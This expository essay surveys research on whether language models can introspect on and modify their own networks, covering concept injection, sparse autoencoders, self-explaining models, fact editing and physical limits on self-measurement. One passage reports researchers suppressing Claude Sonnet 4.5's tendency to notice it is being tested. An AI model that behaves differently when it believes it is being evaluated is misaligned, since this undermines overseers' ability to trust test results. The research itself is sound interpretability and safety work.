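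The models still usually failed. When Lindsey injected "ocean", the model once denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Strong injections could take over the answer completely. When the prompt asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. Models not yet trained to be assistants showed no net ability to detect injections. Lindsey tested no model newer than Opus 4.1, so the rates may differ in later models.

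In another of Lindsey's experiments, the prompt did not mention injection. He asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. It more often said it had meant the word if he injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the word appeared. Injecting the pattern after the word had no such effect. This is good evidence that the model uses an earlier internal state to determine what it intended. But it also invented reasons why "bread" had come to mind, much as people did for the faces they hadn't chosen.

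### Detecting that something is wrong

The injection experiments do not establish what the model detects. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the most favourable layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54 per cent of its intelligible answers, but it did not name the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer. Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

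The wrong guesses had little to do with the concepts Lederman and Mahowald had injected. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and three quarters of those guesses were "apple". The others tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models have an internal signal that something unusual has happened, but that this signal doesn't indicate what it was.

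On this account, a model names the right concept because the injection also pushes it to say that word. Two further experiments support this. When Lederman and Mahowald made the model say the concept's name before the question, it became much better at naming the concept but only a little better at detecting the injection. When they stopped injecting before the model began to answer, it named the concept correctly much less often. Claude's 20 per cent success rate may therefore combine real detection with a word that the injection supplied.

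Some of the detection may not be real either. At one setting, an injected Qwen said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time it said yes when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. At the layers Lederman and Mahowald regard as reliable, it reported its own injections more often than it made any of these other claims, but the difference between those rates is a better measure of its introspection than the full detection rate.

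There is also evidence that the models detect some injections they deny. When they denied an injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as strongly as they did without one, but later layers suppressed the "yes".

Singh and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish tampering with their activations from an unusual prompt. In some trials they injected a concept into the activations, and in others they left the activations alone and used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with the concept (the "gaslight" condition). Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, but they often classified the gaslight trials as injections. When the models could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama still performed near chance, and Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that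 the models may be detecting irregularity in general.

They acknowledge that a system could know what is in its running state without knowing how it got there. People often have a tune in their head and cannot say whether they heard it that morning. A prompt that makes a model obsessed with dust probably does change its running state, so a model that reports an intrusive thought about dust may be partly right. The experiment is therefore evidence against the claim that these models recognize tampering with their activations, but weaker evidence on whether they notice anything inside themselves.

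Much of the disagreement comes from what each group counts as introspection. Lindsey claims that models have a limited and unreliable ability that affects what they say, while Singh and colleagues reject a stronger claim, that models have dedicated self-monitoring. They say the phrase "introspective awareness" suggests this stronger claim. The groups also studied different models. Outsiders cannot inject patterns into Claude, and Lindsey did not include a gaslight condition, so nobody has shown whether Claude would pass that test.

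### Controlling an internal state

To redesign itself, a system needs control over its processing as well as access to it. Lindsey asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. This strengthened the pattern for aquariums in the models' running state. The pattern was weaker, but usually still present, when he told them not to think about aquariums. In Opus 4.1, the pattern faded before the last layer, so it had no visible effect on the text. Lindsey notes that this kind of control might not require introspection, because the instruction names the concept.

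Aoki and colleagues removed that help by adapting neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a signal derived from it. In one version, a person tries to enlarge a circle on a screen without knowing which brain activity controls its size. The researchers told a language model to repeat the same sentence and maximize a score. A classifier calculated the score from the model's activations, for example by how positive in tone they made the sentence appear. For 50 turns, the model received only the score, without being told what it measured.

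If a model could control its own activations, they should have ended up more positive when positive activations were rewarded than when negative ones were. Aoki and colleagues ran 120 comparisons across four models, three kinds of sentence, five layers and two measures, and found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction in 45. That is far more than chance would produce, but every effect was small, and more than half of these 45 results involved sentences about sentiment. For sentiment at the middle layer, the activations became more positive under every kind of feedback, including random scores.

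The models in this study may have been too weak, since the largest had 70 billion weights and none was Claude. The task is also much harder than thinking about aquariums, because the model must first discover which state the score rewards. A system trying to improve its own processing would face a similar problem, since it could not tell from a bad result alone which internal state caused it.

### Which states can be put into words

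*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) proposed a way to find out what a model can report. The idea comes from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain does most of its work in specialized processes that people are unaware of. In this theory, a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many processes can use it and a person can talk about it.

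Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the running state at one layer would affect what the model says. If h is the state at that layer and z is the state at the last layer, for the same word or a later one, the lens uses the average

J = average of ∂z/∂h

over many positions in 1,000 passages of text. The slope ∂z/∂h gives the change in z for a small change in h. Multiplying a state by J, and then converting the result into word scores as the network's last step does, gives a list of words that this state generally disposes the model to say. Averaging over many passages picks out what the model could talk about if the subject came up, and not just what it is about to say.

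When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of states that can be formed by combining a few of these word patterns. The J-space holds only a small part of what the network represents at any moment. When they suppressed it, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic adds in its summary of the work that a model that had represented France in its J-space could then give the country's capital, currency or continent.

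Gurnee and colleagues searched for states that a model could put into words, so the model's ability to report them is unsurprising. Their more interesting finding is that these states also matter for reasoning, while much of the network's other processing happens without them. If that is right, a model could report some of its intermediate results but little of the process that produced them. Ericsson and Simon made a similar distinction for people. The addition case is also consistent with this distinction, although nobody has shown that Claude's two paths lie outside the J-space.

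In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that match a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. Being ready to say "halfway" also differs from noticing that readiness. Some readings look closer to self-monitoring. For example, the word "damn" appeared in the J-space when the model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have.

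Outside researchers have begun to assess the work, but with Anthropic's involvement. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, discuss it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They wrote after several exchanges with Lindsey, and Anthropic's researchers changed their report partly in response to questions raised in those exchanges. The commentary is an informed opinion, not an independent replication of the experiments.

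### From passing states to weights and architecture

The injection, neurofeedback and J-space experiments all concern the running state. In ordinary use, a transformer has no similar access to its weights. The weights determine how each layer transforms the running state, but the network never receives them as values it could attend to. Without tools, it can know about its weights only from their effects on what it does or from what training has taught it about them.

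Some models can describe tendencies they recently acquired in training. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices without describing the choices as risky, and the models then called themselves risk-seeking. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices using a randomly assigned importance for each attribute, and the model could report these importances fairly accurately without seeing examples of its choices. A change in the network's weights produced both the behaviour and the ability to describe it, but the models reported their preferences, not the weights themselves. Singh and colleagues add that the models may be drawing on stored self-knowledge rather than observing a decision as it happens.

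A network can also store knowledge about itself separately from what that knowledge describes. Lindsey and colleagues traced how a language model distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and the mechanism appeared to be separate from the one that retrieves facts about the person. The model can therefore correctly report that a person is unfamiliar without first trying to retrieve facts about them, but this judgement can also be wrong.

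None of these experiments shows a model learning about its own architecture from within. Researchers could test for this by secretly removing a layer from a network, retraining the network until it behaved as before, and checking whether its description of itself changed. Detecting the missing layer would show a kind of self-knowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated.

A model could still help its developers by reporting, for instance, that it is unsure of an answer or inclined to take risks, and researchers have had some success in training models to explain their own features. But such reports may lead developers to fix the wrong thing. An engineer who believed Claude's account of its arithmetic would try to improve the step that carries the 1, which does not appear in Anthropic's trace.

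## Studying one's own network with measuring tools

A surgeon with a brain tumour cannot feel where it is, but she can study a scan of her own head as she would study a patient's. Similarly, an AI system could copy its weights, run the copy on chosen inputs and examine what happens inside, without relying on introspection. The copy stays the same while the system studies it, so studying it doesn't change the result.

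The system would have far better access than the surgeon, since it could read and alter every weight, but it would still have to find out what the weights do. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes this as a reversal of ordinary science. Physicists observe the world and look for mathematics that describes it, while interpretability researchers start with the mathematics and need experiments to find out what it means.

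### From activations to tested descriptions

The first step is to record the copy's running state while it reads a large amount of text. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, the state at one layer for one token is a list of 4,096 numbers. Like a single neuron, one number in the list may respond to several unrelated things, because the network seems to represent more concepts than the list has numbers.

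A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a separate, simpler network that learns a large dictionary of features, like those in Anthropic's attribution graphs, and rebuilds each state by adding a few of their patterns together. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, write the rebuilt state as

ĥ = b + Σ z_f d_f

where d_f is the pattern for feature f, z_f is how active that feature is, and b is a fixed starting point. Training pushes the autoencoder to rebuild the state accurately while keeping most of the z_f at zero.

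Suppose a state has only two numbers, (1.2, 1.6), and the dictionary contains (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for questions and (0.6, 0.8) for poetry. The state equals 1.2 units of French plus 1.6 units of questions, but it also equals 2 units of poetry. The autoencoder will use poetry, because that takes one feature instead of two. This is usually reasonable, since any sentence involves only a few of the concepts a network represents. But if the text was a question in French, the answer is wrong, and the reconstruction can't reveal the error because it is perfect either way.

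The features have no names at first, so a language model reads the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a label, such as "city names". Another model, given only the label, then predicts where the feature will be active in new text. A more accurate prediction indicates a better label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a label that does well on this test may still fail when the data change.

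A good label describes what makes a feature active, but this may be a poor guide to what the feature does, as with the units in Lindsay's image-recognition networks. So researchers also switch the feature off or inject its pattern, and check whether the network's behaviour changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends also checking that the effect matches the label and doesn't extend to other concepts.

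### Models that describe their own features

A language model can do the labelling, so a system could label the features of its own network. Li, Guo and colleagues tested whether it would have any advantage over another model in doing so in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first released in November 2025). They trained "explainer" models to answer three kinds of question about a target model. The first is what sort of input activates a given pattern. The second is what would happen if someone replaced part of the running state with the state from a different input. For example, if the target is completing "Paris is the capital of" and part of its state comes from "Rome is the capital of", does it still answer "France"? The third is how an answer would change if someone removed part of the question, such as a hint. The correct answers came from ordinary interpretability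 methods, so the explainers were learning to predict the results of measurements.

For the question about patterns, the researchers mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B. They inserted a pattern from this model into the explainer's input where a word would normally go, and the explainer wrote a description. When Qwen3-8B or the 70-billion-parameter Llama served as the explainer, the pattern first had to be translated into that model's internal format. The researchers trained every explainer on features from a sparse autoencoder, then tested it on new features, on full activations (whole running states) and on the difference between two states. For features, a language model judged how well the description matched the existing label. For full activations and differences, the score is the correlation between the real activity and the activity predicted from the description, multiplied by 100.

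| Explainer | New features | Full activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| The same, with a cheaper training method | 76.0 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, translation trained beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, translation starting at random | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
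| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The small Llama explained its own full activations much better than a model almost nine times its size did. Even without training it scored 43.3, higher than any version of the 70-billion-parameter model or Qwen, though this was the best of five attempts.

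But Llama-3-8B, an earlier release, did practically as well as the target model itself, so the advantage does not depend on the explainer and target being the same model. Li and colleagues think it depends on how similar the two models' activations are. The large Llama's results support this, since better preparation of the translation step raised its score from 12.6 to 33.8. "Privileged access" in this experiment therefore seems to mean mostly that the explainer and target represent information in similar ways. A model that represents information differently might do as well if the translation were good enough.

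Li and colleagues say that they use "self-explaining" loosely. The explainer starts as a copy of the target and changes during training, while the target stays fixed, so the trained explainer describes an earlier version of itself. Someone also has to record the pattern and give it to the explainer, so the procedure is more like reading a scan than introspecting.

The other two kinds of question gave similar results with Qwen3-8B as the target. Qwen predicted the effect of swapping part of its state exactly right 64 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. For removing a hint, the figures were 83 and 58 per cent. Without this training, Qwen scored only 5 and 9 per cent on the two tasks, so the ability came almost entirely from training. Models also needed less data to explain themselves than to explain another model. With 0.8 per cent of the training features, Llama reached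 89 per cent of its final score on full activations, while Qwen reached 46 per cent of its own final score, which was lower than Llama's.

The labels that served as correct answers were often poor. When the researchers examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero, they blamed the explainer for only about 25 and bad labels for more than 40. One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than", but its official label described technical terms and algorithms. The trained explainer correctly described it as marking contrasts.

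A simpler version of this training uses no dictionary. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, removed each word of a text in turn to find which one most affected a model's answer, then trained the model to name that word. In a test on the sentiment of tweets, removing the word named by the larger of two models changed its answer in 26 per cent of cases after training, up from 14 per cent before. The most it could have reached was about 30 per cent, because even the word found by measurement changed the answer only that often.

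### Explanations of a model that keeps changing

A system that modifies itself has a further problem, because a description of its old network may be wrong about the new one. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that a model's explanations can sometimes stay accurate as the model changes. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change if part of the input, such as a hint, were removed. All the training examples described the model's behaviour before this training. But the training also changed that behaviour somewhat, so a model that had only learned the examples would keep describing its old behaviour.

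When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation usually fitted the new behaviour. This happened 79 per cent of the time for hints, 82 per cent for moral judgements and 63 per cent for refusals. This result depended on a training penalty that kept the model's behaviour fairly close to the original. Without the penalty, behaviour drifted further and the explanations fitted the old model better.

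The model could also explain new habits. Guo and colleagues taught it to answer nonsense questions about invented things, without giving it any example explanations for them. It then correctly predicted its own behaviour on these questions 90.5 per cent of the time, and on unfamiliar nonsense questions 79.8 per cent of the time. They also altered the running state at many points in the hint task and measured how the changes affected the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, against 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the model uses partly the same mechanisms to produce its explanation and its answer.

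The conditions the effect needs are unclear. When the researchers made some training explanations wrong at random, the effect survived if 70 per cent were right and collapsed at 60 per cent. Yet it also survived when the explanations came from a Llama model that agreed with Qwen on only 53 per cent of examples. Perhaps Llama's disagreements followed a pattern, which would make them less harmful than random errors, but the experiments don't settle this. Each model was also trained on only one narrow kind of question.

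These explanations concern which part of an input matters. A self-modifying system might learn from them that its last change had made it easier to sway with hints, but not which weights to correct. Avichal Goel and colleagues have come closer to the weights by training an add-on that lets a model describe, in ordinary language, what a round of further training changed.

### How much the descriptions leave out

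*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the two common measures of how complete a feature dictionary is. The first is how much worse the network predicts text when the rebuilt states replace its real ones. The second is the share of variation in the real states that the rebuilt ones reproduce, which is easier to calculate but doesn't show whether the missing part matters to what the network does.

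The share of variation that an autoencoder reproduces can be very misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B reproduced 99.96 per cent of the variation. A single pattern accounted for nearly all of it, and the autoencoders copied that pattern almost perfectly but missed 33 per cent of the rest. Similarly, if a family spends £500,000 on a house and £600 on everything else in a month, accounts that omit £200 of the £600 still cover 99.96 per cent of the spending. Across the models in the study, standard autoencoders using 64 features at a time missed between 12 and 33 per cent of the variation outside the dominant pattern. An improved design reduced the error by a third for Qwen, but by less than 5 per cent for the others.

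The features an autoencoder does find may depend on chance. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. Common and clear features tend to reappear, while rare ones vary. One would expect this if many states can be split up in several ways, like the French question that looked like poetry. A system that used one dictionary to study itself could therefore mistake a feature that arose by chance in training the autoencoder for a part of its own mind.

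Different tools can also give different results for the same concept. Researchers can train a simple classifier to detect from a network's activations whether a word begins with S, and an autoencoder may have a feature that seems to detect the same thing. On the word "short", the classifier may respond while the feature stays inactive, because a more specific feature for "short" also encodes the first letter. Someone who relied on the first feature alone would wrongly conclude that the network had not represented that letter.

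Natural language autoencoders, which Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, do not use dictionaries. One language model describes a running state in English, another tries to rebuild the state from the description alone, and training improves both models together. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the descriptions are readable and informative, but they also make false claims about the text the target model was reading, and these claims do not become rarer with training. This is not very surprising, since training penalizes a false detail only if it spoils the reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, extended the method and reduced the number of false claims. They also found that long training could make the descriptions less useful for some tasks, even though results on every test had improved early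 on.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a stricter test, judging an explanation of a network by the guarantees it can be used to prove. They trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of several numbers, and wrote computer-assisted proofs of a minimum accuracy for each one.

Running a network on every possible input proves how accurate it is without requiring any understanding of how it works. For a network that finds the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, this takes about 16.8 million runs. Someone who knows that the network attends most to the largest number and then copies it can check those two steps separately, with far less calculation. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing a proof and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism. A more faithful account of the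 mechanism also let them guarantee an accuracy closer to the real one. Yip and colleagues later applied a similar standard to modular addition.

This measure is attractive because a plausible story doesn't shorten a proof. Its main difficulty is small errors that follow no pattern. If an explanation ignores 100 such errors of up to 0.01 each, they will typically add up to about 0.1 or less, because many cancel out. But a proof must allow for the worst case, a total of 1, which may be large enough to make the guarantee worthless. In a large language model, the unexplained part is much bigger than this. The method also needs a precise statement of what the network should do, which is missing for most uses of a language model.

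### AI agents as interpretability researchers

Studying a large network by hand takes too long, so a system studying itself would have to automate the work. Tan and colleagues' 2026 benchmark tested how well AI agents can do one part of this work. Each of ten agents had to search 131,072 features in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, for the one that best represented a concept such as Portuguese text or a job advertisement. Each agent wrote test sentences, saw which features they activated and chose one.

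The agents were good at finding features that distinguish a concept from similar ones. The best, Kimi K3, scored 92.9 out of 100, against 98.9 for features that experts had chosen. The agents were much worse at finding features that change what the model writes. Grok 4.6 scored highest, with 31.5 against 57.8 for the experts' features. The comparison may somewhat favour the experts, since some of their features came from a public collection meant for steering models, but the difference is large.

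Some agents designed their experiments well. Claude Opus 5 found a feature that responded strongly to sentences about cats, tested it on "Copycat killer", and rejected it when the response was even stronger. When looking for a Portuguese feature, the same agent set up the right comparison but misread the result, choosing a feature that responded more to an English translation than to the Portuguese original. Adding that feature's pattern to the running state produced no Portuguese.

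*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that software increasingly finds which components carry out a task, but explaining what they do together still largely requires people. Agents may be more useful for checking research. In *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), agents examined the code and data behind interpretability research as well as the written report. They agreed with human judges more than 80 per cent of the time and found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed.

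The agents in Tan's benchmark studied a 2024 model with 9 billion weights rather than their own networks, and they used tools that people had already built for that model. An agent that examined itself would probably have a much larger network to understand.

### Using the knowledge to change the network

The simplest deliberate change is steering, which adds a feature's pattern to the network's running state. If the addition is the same for every token, an engineer can build it into the network permanently. Steering can be useful without a full explanation of the behavior it changes. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers used it to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to notice that it was being tested, so that they could see how it behaved otherwise. The researchers did not need to know how the model recognized a test.

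Steering is also crude. In the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, one agent chose a feature meant to represent clinical symptoms. When the feature's pattern was added, the model answered a request to introduce itself with a rambling medical history. For property listings, the feature one agent chose had more of the intended effect than a narrower one, but it raised the share of broken or repetitive answers from 32.5 to 52.5 per cent.

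Editing the weights can be more precise. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published a method called ROME for changing a single fact, for example so that a model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They first garbled the name in the input, then restored parts of the original running state one at a time to see which brought back the right answer. This pointed to certain middle layers. A table of weights W in such a layer converts a pattern k, which represents the subject, into another pattern that carries facts about it. To make W convert k into a new pattern v, the simplest edit is

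W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

which gives W′k = v. For any other subject, with pattern m, the edit shifts the result by a fraction (kᵀm)/(kᵀk) of the full change. If m is unrelated to k, this is zero. If the fraction is 0.3, the other subject receives 30 per cent of a change meant for the Eiffel Tower. ROME adjusts the formula to disturb common patterns less, but some overlap usually remains.

An optimizer adjusts the numbers in v until the model answers "Rome", so nobody has to know what those numbers mean. In Koch's terms, the edit would be reflexive about where to make the change but blind about what to write there. Even knowing where to make the change may help little, since Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that locating a fact this way did not predict which layer was best to edit.

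Some side effects of editing were avoidable. In 2024 Wanli Yang and colleagues reported that a single ROME edit could occasionally ruin a model's performance on unrelated tasks. Akshat Gupta and colleagues traced such collapses to irregularities in the editing software, and a corrected version did not cause them.

Other failures occur because facts depend on one another. An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome should also change the model's answers about which country the tower is in and which language a tourist there should use to order. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested about 5,000 edits in 2023 and found that editing methods often failed to update such consequences. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better, although that changes only the running state.

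Early tests also made editing look more reliable than it was. Many gave the model the correct answer word by word while it was producing its own. In 2025 Yang and colleagues made edited models write their answers unaided, and the success rate fell from about 96 per cent to 38.5 per cent. When they applied 1,000 edits in sequence, the methods mostly failed.

These edits change one fact or one tendency at a time. Broader skills probably involve many layers, and engineers still improve these skills mainly by further training.

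## Whether quantum physics limits self-description

Several results, which forbid different things, lie behind the worry that no system could ever obtain a complete description of itself. The one that bears most directly on self-description holds without any quantum physics. Quantum physics, the theory of matter at the scale of atoms and electrons, adds to the worry because computers and brains consist of atoms. It forbids exact copying in some cases, and a system that studies or edits its own network usually starts by copying it exactly. Many quantum measurements also change the thing measured.

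### The no-cloning theorem

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can also be in a combination of the two, called a superposition, which physicists write as

a|0⟩ + b|1⟩

If a qubit is in the state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where a and b are real numbers, measuring it gives 0 with probability a² and 1 with probability b². The measurement also leaves the qubit in the state that matches the result, so a and b are lost.

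In 1982 William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and separately Dennis Dieks, proved that no machine can copy an unknown qubit. Suppose a machine could. Given a 0 and a blank qubit, it would produce |0⟩|0⟩, and given a 1 it would produce |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum theory is linear, which means that a machine's effect on a superposition follows from its effect on each part. Given a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, the machine must therefore produce

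a|0⟩|0⟩ + b|1⟩|1⟩

But two real copies would be

(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩) = a²|0⟩|0⟩ + ab|0⟩|1⟩ + ab|1⟩|0⟩ + b²|1⟩|1⟩

The two can match only if ab is zero, which means the qubit was either 0 or 1 to begin with. For example, if a and b are equal, the machine's two qubits always agree when measured, whereas two real copies would disagree half the time.

The machine in the proof copies 0 and 1 perfectly, so the theorem doesn't prevent copying ordinary data. Anyone who knows how a qubit was prepared can also prepare another in the same way, because a known a and b are just two numbers. Quantum teleportation can move even an unknown superposition from one qubit to another, but it destroys the original. A system that kept part of itself in unknown superpositions could therefore move that part to new hardware but could not back it up.

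The copier in von Neumann's self-reproducing machine could not duplicate a tape of qubits in arbitrary superpositions. But his design needs only a tape of distinguishable symbols, such as DNA with its four chemical letters.

### Measurements that disturb

Measuring a qubit and building a second one from the results does not get around the no-cloning theorem, however careful the measurement. Busch notes in *Is the Quantum State (an) Observable?* that completely general proofs rule out determining the state of an individual quantum system, although people keep proposing new ways to do it. The two impossibilities support each other, because anyone who could determine an unknown state could prepare copies of it, and anyone who could copy it could determine it by measuring many copies.

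Svozil derives a limit on self-measurement from the disturbance that measuring causes. To inspect part of itself, a system has to interact with that part, which changes it. If every measurement changed the value it was meant to reveal, the reasoning behind the halting problem would yield a measurement that the system could not perform on itself. Svozil accepts that in classical physics, the physics of everyday objects, the disturbance could in principle be made as small as desired. In his example, a very light pendulum used to measure a very heavy one hardly changes the heavy one's swing. In quantum physics, the measuring device and the object must exchange at least one quantum of action, a fixed minimum amount, so the disturbance cannot be reduced to zero.

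Hansen and Wolf (2018), in *The Measurement Problem Is the “Measurement” Problem*, are less sure about the classical case. They draw on Popper's 1950 paper to argue that, with mechanics alone, getting information out of a system involves disturbances that nobody can trace. They say physicists keep the errors small by borrowing from another theory, for example by using light to locate a moving body.

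A measurement can disturb what it measures and still give a complete reading. An ordinary computer's main memory stores each bit as an electric charge, and reading the bit drains the charge, so the chip writes the bit back afterward. It can do this because the bit has only two possible values and one reading is enough to determine which it held. An unknown superposition can't be restored this way, because a single measurement doesn't reveal the full state.

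Copying a system can also make up for the information a test destroys. *Automata* recounts a theorem by the mathematician Edward Moore about a purely mechanical machine with four internal states, which shows a 0 or a 1 and has two buttons. For any two of its states, some series of button presses will tell them apart. Yet no series can reveal which of the four states the machine started in, because pressing either button first sends two of the states to the same next state. The two buttons merge different pairs, so an experimenter with two identical copies could press a different button on each and work out the starting state. An experimenter cannot make such a copy of an unknown quantum state.

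The recursion theorem allows a system to hold a complete theory of itself. Svozil's limit on self-measurement is compatible with this, because a theory gives the rules by which the system works, while a measurement is an attempt to find out what state it is in.

### Breuer's theorem

*The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The observer could be a person, an instrument or a few memory cells.

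An observer A measures a system T that contains it. Each state s of T determines a state of A, R(s), which describes only A and leaves out the rest of T. Once A has finished measuring, its own state is all the evidence it has. *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements* (2012) calls the step from A's state back to the state of T an "inference map". Because A is part of T, the inference has to agree with A's own state. If A is in state a and infers that T is in state s, then R(s) must be a.

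The theorem assumes that A is properly included in T, so that at least two different states of the whole leave A in the same state:

R(s) = R(s′) = a, where s ≠ s′

In the proof, A is in the same state a whether the whole is in state s or s′. A therefore draws the same conclusion in both cases, so it cannot tell s from s′.

A machine with 16 switches, four of which serve as a gauge, has 65,536 possible states. The gauge has only 16, so each reading fits an average of 4,096 states of the machine. Even a gauge of 15 switches would leave two states for each reading. This example is classical, and Breuer's theorem covers both classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance affects how they change. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) describes the reason for the classical limit as obvious: the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (independent ways to vary) than the whole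 system.

Quantum physics adds some less obvious cases. Mayburov (2004), in *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem*, considers an observer who measures a particle in a superposition of two states. If these are "up" and "down", with equal weight, the particle and the observer's record could end up together in either of these states:

|up⟩|"up"⟩ + |down⟩|"down"⟩

|up⟩|"up"⟩ − |down⟩|"down"⟩

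An outsider with access to both the particle and the observer could tell plus from minus. On Breuer's account, the observer cannot, because in both cases the observer's own state is an even mixture of "up" and "down". Breuer derives the general corollary that observers cannot measure the quantum correlations between themselves and an outside system.

The theorem doesn't rule out a system having a complete description of its own state in some cases. Suppose the machine with 16 switches is using eight, knows that the other eight are off, and copies the first eight onto the second. It now has an exact record of its whole earlier state. Because it has just made the copy, the two halves must match, so its whole present state can also be inferred from the second eight. This doesn't contradict Breuer, whose theorem concerns all 65,536 states, most of which the copying procedure never produces. A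 system that knows enough about how its parts depend on one another can therefore infer the whole from a part, much as a quine's template determines the rest of the program.

Hansen and Wolf also question one of Breuer's premises. Breuer treats every statement about a physical system as a set of states, and observation as something the theory can describe. They doubt that any formal language can fully capture an observer's experience, though they present this as a concern, not a proof. Their objection has some force if the observer is a person, but it matters much less for a machine, where "observing" can simply mean that a number has appeared in memory.

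Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. An observer is perfect for a property if it gives the right answer whatever state the observed system is in. Aerts assumes that for every state in which an observer answers a question perfectly, it has another in which its yes and no are swapped. If the observer examines itself in the swapped state to check whether it is perfect, it should answer "no". But that answer would be correct, so the observer would be perfect after all and should have said "yes". From this contradiction, which resembles the liar paradox, Aerts concludes that no observer can perfectly observe its own state, although real observers may be right nearly all the time. A second observer could check the first, as when engineers calibrate one instrument against another, but nobody would have checked the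 second.

### Albert's automaton

In 1983 David Albert, a physicist and philosopher, described a case in which quantum physics seems to give a system an advantage in knowing itself. The system is an automaton with two memory registers. The first measures whether an electron's spin is up or down, which leaves the electron and register in the "plus" state described above. The second then measures whether the electron and the first register are jointly in that state, and records "yes".

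The automaton now has a record of the spin and a correct prediction about the joint state. No outsider could have both, because measuring the spin from outside would destroy the plus state. The automaton also cannot pass this knowledge on, because telling anyone the spin would correlate that person's memory with the electron and make the prediction about the plus state unreliable. *The Gödelizing Quantum-Mechanical Automata* quotes Albert's conclusion that there are combinations of facts an automaton can predict only about itself.

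This is compatible with Breuer's theorem. The second register can distinguish plus from minus because it is outside the system it measures. The larger system that includes the second register still has states that the automaton cannot distinguish.

The example depends on the first measurement leaving the superposition intact. If a measurement makes one outcome real and eliminates the other, as some theories hold, the plus state would already be gone. If both outcomes persist, the first register holds "up" in one part of the superposition and "down" in the other, and it is hard to say that the automaton knows the spin. *Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement* (1998) argues that people have usually drawn the wrong conclusion from such cases, and that a system could predict and measure both incompatible quantities but could not know both at once.

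The automaton would also need almost perfect isolation. A computer gives off heat and stray signals that carry traces of its memory's contents, and these have the same effect as telling someone the spin. Even with that isolation, the automaton's special knowledge would concern its running state and would have no obvious use in redesign.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Some people think that no description in terms of programs could fit a human mind. The philosopher John Lucas argued this in 1961 from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989).

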